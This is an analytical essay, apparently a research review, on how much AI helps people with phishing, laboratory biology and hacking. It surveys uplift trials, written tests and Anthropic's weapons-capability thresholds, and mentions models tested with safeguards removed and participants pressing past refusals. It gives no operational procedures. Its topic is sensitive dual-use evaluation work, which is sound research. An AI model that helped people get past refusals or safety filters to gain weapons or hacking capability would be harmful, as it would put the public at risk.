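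Cost also depends on the outcome the attacker wants, so an operation could gather signatures cheaply even if lasting changes of opinion are expensive. If the 12.8- and 19.7-point gains in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues carried over to conversations that cost $3.68, each extra signature would cost between $19 and $29, compared with $74 for a lasting change of opinion.

### Cheaper attempts can be worse, and defenders have AI too

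Each of these calculations holds fixed a quantity that may change. In the opening example, the message that costs $0.05 is profitable at the old message's success rate of 1 in 10,000. If the rate drops to 1 in 25,000, the message is worth only $0.04 on average, and sending it loses money again.

Filters could cause a much larger drop. Heiding and colleagues also tested AI as a detector, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. If a filter stopped that share of the AI-written emails in their profit model, the expected revenue from each would fall from $1.72 to less than five cents, below the attacker's costs. The researchers nonetheless argue that AI strengthens attackers' incentives far more than it helps defenders. Based on their own figures, this seems to depend on whether email providers use such filters.

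The test doesn't establish that providers could use Claude to filter phishing emails. Claude raised no false alarms, but the sample contained only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. No company could tolerate losing that much real mail. Defenders also have to scan every email. If scanning costs a tenth of a cent per email and a company receives 200 legitimate emails for every phishing email, it spends about 20 cents per phishing email, four times the attacker's non-labour costs in the profit model.

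Attackers may also reduce each other's profits. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits they estimate may last only until people and companies adapt. If cheap AI brings in ten times as many fraudsters and they all write to the same people, recipients may become more suspicious and the most gullible may have no money left. A message worth $0.10 to the first fraudster could then be worth much less to the tenth.

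## Did AI help novices do laboratory biology?

Attempts to make biological weapons are far too rare for researchers to measure their outcomes, as they can with fraud and propaganda. Researchers instead test whether AI helps beginners do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

The largest test of this kind found no uplift on its main outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI, and counted how many finished three core tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI. But the AI group did slightly better on most of the other outcomes, so people can cite the same trial for opposite conclusions.

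### How the trial worked

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and the other 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

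The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also did a warm-up exercise, measuring small volumes of liquid, and a final task, measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, had to work out which materials to ask for, and could try each task as often as they liked.

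The researchers took unusual care over the comparison. They blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, and only four people in that group later admitted to using any. Leaving those four out changed none of the conclusions. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups' work together, so the people judging a sample didn't know whether its maker had used AI. (The participants knew, of course.)

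### The outcomes chosen in advance

Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered its main outcome, which was whether a participant finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three, as did five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the finishing rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

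The researchers had also planned to compare success on each task, and to record a milestone in each one.

| Task | Finished, with AI | Finished, internet only | Milestone, with AI | Milestone, internet only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 18.2% | 9.2% |

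None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest is success at growing cells, where luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The usual cutoff is 5%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the lead was larger (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. I would put less weight on this result, because people already knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep coming.

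AI also seems to have made people faster at growing cells. The researchers had specified time to success as an exploratory outcome before they knew who was in which group. They report that the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, counting people who never succeeded as if they had taken the whole study period. Half of the AI group had succeeded after about 31 days and half of the internet group after about 45, so the difference in medians is about two weeks. AI did not clearly save time on the other two core tasks.

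Some of the apparent gain in producing a virus may be a gain in growing cells, since participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus. Among those who did, 14 of 53 in the AI group (about 26%) produced the virus, compared with 9 of 42 in the internet group (about 21%), a narrower gap than the table suggests.

Milestones can measure progress that a pass-or-fail result misses, but only if people reach them on the way to the goal. In the virus task, 14 people in the AI group reached the goal and only ten reached the milestone, so the milestone is of little use for measuring partial progress. The researchers measured the two differently. They also lowered the bar for success after the study ended, because they had given participants too little material to meet the original one. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they can't have done it to favour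 AI.

The choice between milestone and completion matters most for the DNA assembly task. More people reached the milestone with AI than without it (22 versus 18), but fewer finished (12 versus 14). The numbers are small, so chance could easily explain the reversal. AI may also have helped some weaker participants reach the milestone, after which they got stuck.

### Nine finishers are very few

Nine people finished in total, far fewer than the planners expected. Based on pilot simulations, they had assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI (about 14 people) and 40.4% with it (about 31). A trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

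So few people finished that two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% to the internet group's 6.6%. To count as finishing, one person had to complete all three core tasks. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four completed all three tasks. In the internet group, nine produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA, and five completed all three.

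Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the 6.6% finishing rate they observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would be a rise to about 12.3%. So if AI had nearly doubled the share of novices who finished, the trial would probably have found no significant difference. Its chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 was still only 73%.

The trial is good evidence against the absolute gain it was designed to find, but weak evidence against the corresponding relative gain. The planners assumed a gain of 21.6 percentage points, or a risk ratio of about 2.15. The trial's confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, far below 21.6. The interval for the risk ratio extends up to 2.62, so 2.15 is well inside it.

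Doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 percentage points. The difference in points is the better guide to how many of these participants AI could have helped to succeed. Real attackers would have to do much more than three prepared exercises, and their unaided success rate is unknown and probably far lower. To estimate how much AI would raise that rate, an analyst would need the ratio of success rates with and without AI, which the trial estimates imprecisely.

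The result was still a surprise. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 people who predicted it in advance. The median prediction was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, came closest at 8% and 16%, but even they expected AI to help much more than it did.

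### What the researchers added after seeing the results

Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They label this as an analysis they hadn't planned before seeing the data. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are similar to some degree, so a good result on one task raises the estimate for the others. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability.

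By the statistical model's estimate, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all.

Two intervals from this trial end at 2.62 by coincidence, and they are easy to confuse. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is for the registered main outcome, finishing all three core tasks, and is based on nine finishers. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is the later model's estimate for a hypothetical single task. When the researchers write that their results exclude average uplift above about 2.6-fold, they are referring to the second interval.

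The model also estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for finishing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw risk ratio for the same outcome was 0.79. The estimated effect of AI changes from slightly harmful to modestly helpful because the model also uses results from the tasks where the AI group did better. This is reasonable if AI's effects are similar across tasks, but the DNA task is some reason to doubt that they are.

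In its plain-language summary, Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, puts AI's likely effect at between 0.69 and 2.4 times. The range appears right after the finishing rates of 5% and 7%, but it seems to come from the statistical model. Readers who mistake it for the uncertainty in those rates will think the trial was more precise than it was.

The other later analysis split four of the tasks (all but the warm-up) into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached every step except the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site reports 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22, probably because it counts only the core tasks. Another statistical model put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

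The 22 comparisons behind the 21-out-of-22 result are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for a while. The first step in each task was just to report having begun. The result also depends on the threshold for success. On the registered milestone for producing a virus, the AI group was slightly behind, but it was ahead in the step analysis, which applied a more lenient threshold to the same measurement.

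A step can also be badly defined. The original analysis of the DNA task counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that most had known what to do but lacked the manual skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the group's chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA that happened to include the right ones. Judging by what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had both the right pieces and a method that could have worked.

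Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. So beginners' lack of manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed, and wrong advice from the AI more of one. The 41% is probably inflated, because people who chose correctly were likely to be more capable in other ways as well. The distinction still matters, because a new model can give better advice but can't improve the user's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

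### Does partial progress count?

People who regard partial progress as real help point out that the trial stopped after eight weeks, while an attacker has no such deadline. AI users got further on average and progressed faster in growing cells, and some of that progress would probably lead to finished work eventually. Attackers can also work in groups, with one member growing the cells and another assembling the DNA. Success on single tasks then matters more than how many individuals can do everything.

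The opposing argument is that an attack requires every step, so someone who completes six of seven has made nothing and adds nothing to expected harm. If novices all fail at the sixth step, AI could help every one of them get from the second to the fifth without any more of them succeeding. On this view, the result on 21 of 22 steps shows where beginners fail, and policymakers should care only about the share who finish.

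The trial gives some support to each side. The AI group's early lead in growing cells lasted to the end and became a higher success rate, but its lead in assembling DNA disappeared at the final step. I think partial progress should count for something in forecasting, because a group that is further along has less left to learn, and newer models may help it past the step where it got stuck. But it shouldn't count as uplift in the ability to finish until someone shows that the people who got further do eventually finish. A longer trial could test this fairly directly.

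More people starting also matters if it means more attempts. A larger share of the AI group began each of the tasks that the researchers had divided into steps. But all the participants had accepted a paid place in a laboratory, so the trial can't show whether AI would encourage people to begin who otherwise wouldn't have.

### Participants lost faith in the AI

The researchers also asked participants how much AI helped, or would have helped. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less convinced that it was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

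Users' ratings of how much a tool helped them are easy to collect, but users are not necessarily the best judges. The AI users could see every wrong answer they received, but not how long the cells would have taken them without AI. The internet users could blame their difficulties on not having AI, which they had never tried in this laboratory. A survey of only the AI users in week eight would have made it seem that AI was becoming less helpful, while a survey of only the internet users would have made it seem that AI was becoming more helpful.

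The AI users may also have been right to be disappointed. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Hong and colleagues point out that the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users weren't simply having a worse time. If the decline in ratings reflects the models' errors, the ratings help show where the AI failed, even though they can't measure uplift.

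People who used the AI heavily did not succeed at growing cells significantly more often than those who used it lightly. That could mean that extra use doesn't help, or that people who are stuck ask more questions.

### How far the result carries

Several features of the trial made the work easier than an attack would be. The participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed. Some of the tasks were simplified, and participants never had to use the product of one task in the next. The virus was harmless and simpler to make than many others. The models also ran without the safety filters that members of the public would face. So the finishing rates of 5% and 7% are not estimates of how many novices could build a dangerous virus.

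Making the work easier for both groups has a less obvious effect on the measured uplift. The trial left out planning a laboratory and finding suppliers, so it may understate how much AI helps if AI is especially good at those tasks, or overstate it if AI is poor at them.

Other features held the AI group back. Participants worked four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, that trials like this one measure the model's ability combined with the user's ability to draw on it. With practice or better tools, users could get more from the same model.

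The models used in the trial are also old now, and Righetti counted four new frontier models released while it was running. He argues for running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker written tests that companies can give to every model. Novices gain much more from AI on written biology tests, such as those in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), than they did in this laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks a shortage of people able to run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money.

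These reservations make it hard to know how much the result should change anyone's view of the danger. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance that human action, accidental or deliberate, would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

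The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, in which 25% of people finished with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate in that case was 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double their estimate of the risk. These estimates are judgements that can't be checked, but they suggest that informed people see finishing these tasks as one obstacle among several.

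### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics accept the result but argue that it concerns the wrong people. A trained biologist knows what to ask an AI and can spot a wrong answer, so these critics expect experts to benefit from a better model well before beginners do. Companies that wait for novices to succeed before tightening their safeguards may act too late. Past attackers also tended not to be novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

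The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if they could. A country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include only 0.2 of them on average. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

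Whether that makes novices more important to test depends on how unlikely they are to succeed. If AI raises an expert's chance from 10% to 20%, it adds 0.02 expected successes across the country. If it raises a novice's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, it adds only 0.003, so expert uplift matters about seven times as much. If the novice's chance goes from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it adds 0.3, and novice uplift matters 15 times as much. These probabilities are invented, and the trial can't supply real ones, because a novice's chance of completing an attack is very different from the 5% rate at which novices completed three prepared exercises. Experts might also do more damage with each success, which would make expert uplift matter more.

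The reanalysis of the DNA task partly supports the critics. Much of what went wrong there happened because novices followed bad advice, some of which an experienced biologist would probably have rejected. But that biologist may not have needed the advice. Uplift is likely to be greatest for people who know enough to catch the AI's mistakes but still lack a particular skill, and Hong and colleagues did not recruit anyone like that.

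Experts are harder to test. Righetti notes in his post for METR that expert teams are difficult to recruit, and that success is difficult to define when the work is new. Experts also differ from each other much more than beginners do, so two small groups of them may be unequal from the start. Researchers could get around this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, with half using AI first. They could then compare each expert's results with and without AI, provided that the two tasks are equally hard and that what people learn from the AI on one doesn't help them with the other.

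## Why do written biology tests show larger gains than laboratory work?

AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the laboratory tasks set by Hong and colleagues. On written biology tests, novices with models from about the same time did far better than novices without them. The main evidence comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which Zhang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities published in February 2026. ("In silico" means on a computer rather than at a laboratory bench.)

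Fifty-seven people took part. Ten of them, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without AI. The eight sets of tasks covered skills relevant to biosecurity, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

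After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, which treats the odds ratio as a risk ratio. Going from 5% to 17% makes someone about 3.4 times as accurate.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. On a similar test about handling human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The paper calls the second gap larger, which is true in percentage points (31 against 23) but not as a ratio (4.0 against 5.4).

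Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts got 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. They beat the novices on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half for a task. More time might have helped the experts considerably, so these results don't show that a novice with AI knows as much as a virologist.

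### When the AI does better by itself

Novices using AI often scored lower than the AI alone. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, and novices using AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. A novice who submitted the AI's answers to the molecular biology questions unchanged might have roughly doubled their score.

The novices did best relative to models working alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. This is weak evidence because a few participants found exam questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early.

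As in the laboratory trial, the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured is probably a low estimate of what the same models could add on the same tests. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, and anyone could learn to do that in an afternoon.

Testing the AI alone can overstate uplift. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without help, but someone in a laboratory has to decide what to ask, describe what went wrong and act on the reply. Developers could publish scores for the AI alone, for people using it and for people without it. If the model alone does much better than its users, a finding of little uplift may not last long.

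### The first written studies found little

Written tests haven't always shown large gains. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND had 12 teams of three plan a biological attack over seven weeks. Some teams had one of two AI models and the rest had only the internet. Experts graded the viability of each plan on a nine-point scale and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The plans in every group were far from viable. With four teams in each condition, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

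OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Graders marked their written answers out of 10 for accuracy and completeness. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI called these gains mild and reported that they were not statistically significant.

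That last finding depended on the choice of significance threshold. The study had five measures and five stages of the task, and 25 comparisons at the usual 5% cutoff should produce about one false alarm even if AI does nothing. OpenAI corrected for this by demanding stronger evidence for each result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was too strict. Reducing false alarms this way also makes real effects easier to miss, which is a drawback in a study meant to give early warning. Even a statistically significant gain of 0.88 points might not matter in practice, because nobody knows whether an attacker whose answers improve from, say, 5 to 5.88 out of 10 is any closer to succeeding.

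Both studies used models from 2023. The most likely reason later written tests show more uplift is that models have improved since then, but the tests also measured different outcomes. RAND's experts judged whether a whole plan could work, while most of Zhang and colleagues' questions had a fixed right answer.

### From points to fatal errors

Anthropic has since published a series of trials in which people write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven AI developers, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six. (OpenAI's GPT-4 study was 18 months old by then.)

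To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The average score was 25% without Claude and 63% with it. In its *System card* (2025), published with the model, Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. It released the model under stricter protections, a decision it later described as precautionary.

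Graders using such a list award points for every part that is right, so a plan can earn most of the points and still contain a mistake that ruins it. A score of 63% therefore doesn't mean that 63% of the plans would have worked.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial that counted such mistakes. It asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write a complete procedure for making a difficult virus by a published method. Graders scored each procedure on a 96-point scale and checked it for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had averaged fewer than 1.8 of these errors.

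The last column of this table is a rough calculation of how often a plan would pass all 18 checks if the checks were equally hard and independent.

| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical errors | Implied chance of none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
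| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's mark for a notable result | n/a | 1.8 | 15% |

Whether AI appears to help depends on which outcome the reader picks. Anthropic reports that people using Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than people with only the internet. But nobody in either group produced a complete procedure, so AI did not increase the share of plans that would work. Counting critical errors, like counting milestones reached, captures partial progress, and it gives no credit for pages of correct but useless detail.

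An error count can also make progress look steadier than it is. A drop from 6.6 errors to 4.3 is about the same size as a drop from 4.3 to 1.8, but in the rough calculation the first raises the chance of a flawless plan by less than one percentage point and the second raises it by about 14. A developer could therefore see the average fall slowly from one model to the next and still be close to a sharp rise in workable plans. The true percentages would differ because real errors tend to cluster, and a laboratory team might find and fix some errors.

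The differences between models are also uncertain. People with the newer Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance, or perhaps because they had three days instead of four to complete their 16 hours of work. Anthropic adds that there would be a large gap between writing even a perfect procedure and carrying it out.

### What would count as crossing the line?

Anthropic uses these trials, experts' ratings and automated tests to judge its models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and under its April 2026 wording a model reached it if it could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic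 conceded that many models already met a very literal reading of that wording, because they make experts more productive.

Anthropic then changed the definition. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons, and by September the company was asking whether a model could substitute for the scarce specialists a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is clearer, but it uses a different outcome variable. A model that halves the time a team of specialists needs but replaces none of them gives real help without meeting the threshold.

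A model can fall short of the CB-2 threshold and still provide a lot of uplift. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this model was also below CB-2 and showed no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

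Anthropic most recently assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, and again decided that the model did not reach CB-2. (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one model, and that Fable has the stronger biology safeguards.) *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a regular reviewer of these documents, agrees with the decision and quotes the results behind it. Teams had 16 hours to produce a research plan. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5 two months earlier. Yet no plan to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

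Uplift measured by time saved nearly doubled in two months, but even the best plan remained poor on feasibility. Anthropic has good reason to put more weight on feasibility, since saving three weeks on a plan that won't work helps an attacker little. But graders had to guess the time saved on work that nobody did, and the feasibility scores describe what people could write in 16 hours, while a real team could keep revising for months.

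Mowshowitz objects that it is unclear what higher number would have changed the decision. Anthropic had published such a number for its expert ratings in April. The decision would have changed if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given the model the top mark for uplift, but none did. Mowshowitz expects that some future model will overcome the weaknesses that limit current models, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

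Anthropic had raised a similar concern in February about an automated test of creative biology. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% on it, while biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on a sample of the questions. The company could not say what score should count as a pass, warned that gradual gains can make it hard to notice when a model crosses an important threshold, and would not rely on the test to rule out danger.

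### Why the laboratory gain is smaller

The gap between the written tests and the laboratory is somewhat narrower than it looks from the headline figures. If unaided novices get 5% of answers right, Zhang and colleagues' confidence interval for the odds ratio converts to a risk ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The statistical model in the laboratory trial estimated a risk ratio of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task. These ranges overlap slightly, so chance may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

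Written tests leave out manual skill, an obstacle in the laboratory that can hide AI's benefit without shrinking the ratio between the groups. Suppose AI raises the share of novices with a workable plan from 5% to 17%, and 30% of those with a workable plan have the manual skill to carry it out. Then 1.5% finish without AI and 5.1% with it. The ratio is still 3.4, but in groups of 77 people that is about one finisher against four, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Manual difficulty can't explain the whole gap, though, because the upper end of the laboratory trial's wide confidence interval for finishing was below 3.4. AI also helped least with assembling DNA, where much of the trouble was wrong advice about which pieces to order, a problem that doesn't depend on manual skill.

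Test format probably matters more. Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test lists several statements, and a person has to pick out every correct one. With five statements, random guessing succeeds 3% of the time, so the 5.1% that novices scored without AI is close to guessing. With a baseline that low, the ratio between scores with and without AI can be very large. The test also supplies the question and the possible answers, whereas novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask.

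In a long virology exercise in the written study, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the scientific paper that described the method. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search, the step where AI helps most. The result fits the idea that much of the uplift on written tests comes from finding information quickly, though a mistake in the instructions makes it harder to interpret.

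If so, more time should narrow the gap, because people without AI can eventually find the same information. Participants in the laboratory trial had 156 hours, compared with at most 13 in the written study. But extra hours alone don't seem to be enough, because in the written study the scores of people without AI hardly improved however long they worked. Laboratory work also provides feedback. When cells die, a novice can see that something is wrong, search again and retry, whereas someone taking a written test doesn't learn which answers were wrong until it is over.

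Feedback matters because novices are poor at spotting errors themselves. When participants in the written study said they were 100% confident, those with AI averaged about 45% accuracy and those without it about 35%. On a test, it makes sense for a novice who would otherwise be right one time in 20 to trust a model that is right half the time. In a procedure, however, errors accumulate. If a procedure requires four correct choices and the model is right half the time on each, a novice who always trusts it succeeds about 6% of the time.

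Specialists can interrupt that chain. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Reviewers found that some of the model's doses and yields were guesses, and it readily corrected its plans when someone objected. A novice loses one mark for each missed error on a written test with separate questions, but a single missed error in a laboratory can delay the work by weeks. This difference, together with the low baseline that the test format creates, seems to explain more of the gap than manual skill does, though no study has separated their effects.

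### What a written score can establish

A low score on a written test is useful evidence of little uplift, because a model that can't answer questions about a procedure, even with good tools and a skilled user, is unlikely to guide a novice through it. If the model scores well, missing knowledge is no longer the obstacle, but whether people could do the work still depends on everything the test didn't measure.

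Developers can't rule out risk with biology tests that every new model passes. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on Anthropic's version of the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 22%, and exceeded the company's threshold on both of its long virology tasks. The case for safety therefore now depends on trials with small groups and on experts' opinions. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, highlights this reliance on labour-intensive evaluations.

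Experts' opinions can conflict. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third gave it zero. Participants' own estimates are no more reliable. Of the 32 people who worked on the two Mythos 5.2 scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but none of them had tried to do so.

Checking written tests against laboratory trials, as Righetti proposes, would make the tests much more informative. Researchers could give the same novices a written test and then the laboratory work, with AI available to half of them. If the people whose scores AI raised most also got furthest in the laboratory, a cheap test could substitute for an expensive trial. If they didn't, a score increase from 5% to 17% would be weak evidence of what anyone could make.

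## Why did the same hacking challenges suggest little uplift and then a lot?

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory biology, because the whole job happens on a computer and researchers can check directly whether someone broke in. RAND tested one set of hacking challenges twice and published the results four weeks apart. In the trial, published in May 2026, AI made little clear difference to how many people completed the challenges, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. In the retest, published in June, an AI agent solved every challenge in under an hour.

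These results are consistent because RAND first measured how much chatbots from 2025 helped people hack, and then measured how well an agent from 2026 could hack with hardly any help from people.

### People with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In the trial, 157 people of varying skill had eight hours to work through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a complete attack on a practice target. Half could use leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half formed control groups without AI.

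On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant at any skill level.

An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, but a trial of this size can't pin it down. Imagine 39 novices in each group, of whom 8 finish without AI and 15 with it. That is a gain of 18 points with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 38. (The counts are invented, but 157 people split by skill and by access to AI can't make groups much larger than that.)

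The harder chains are uninformative for another reason. Nearly everyone failed them, and completion rates leave out partial progress, as they did in the biology trial.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may help the least skilled people most, as other studies have found, though they call the evidence limited. The easiest chain may also have left technical participants little room to improve. If 90% of a group can finish without AI, AI can raise the group's completion rate by at most 10 percentage points.

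### Help with getting started

Novices gained most on the first questions of the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to keep going. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks. Beginners plausibly need the most help at the start. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, point out that hacking contests are hard for novices to get into because the tools are complex and the way of working is opaque.

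The completion rate doesn't show whether AI helped with onboarding or execution. If 40% of novices get past the first question in a chain of five, and 70% of those remaining get past each later one, about 10% finish. If AI raises the pass rate on the first question to 70% and does nothing else, about 17% finish. If it instead raises the pass rate on each of the other four to 80%, about 16% finish.

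Execution uplift makes existing attackers succeed more often, while onboarding uplift can add attempts by turning people who would have given up into attackers. RAND therefore urges AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and tells security teams to prepare for more persistent ones.

Researchers could test whether the novices needed AI to get started, or just a decent introduction, by giving a control group a good beginner's tutorial covering the first questions. If the tutorial closed most of the gap, AI would still provide real onboarding uplift over an unguided novice, but little over one who had found the tutorial.

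The models' refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore estimated uplift from models with their safeguards on, whereas Hong and colleagues switched the filters off in their biology trial. Comparing the two as if both had measured what the models could do would understate the hacking result.

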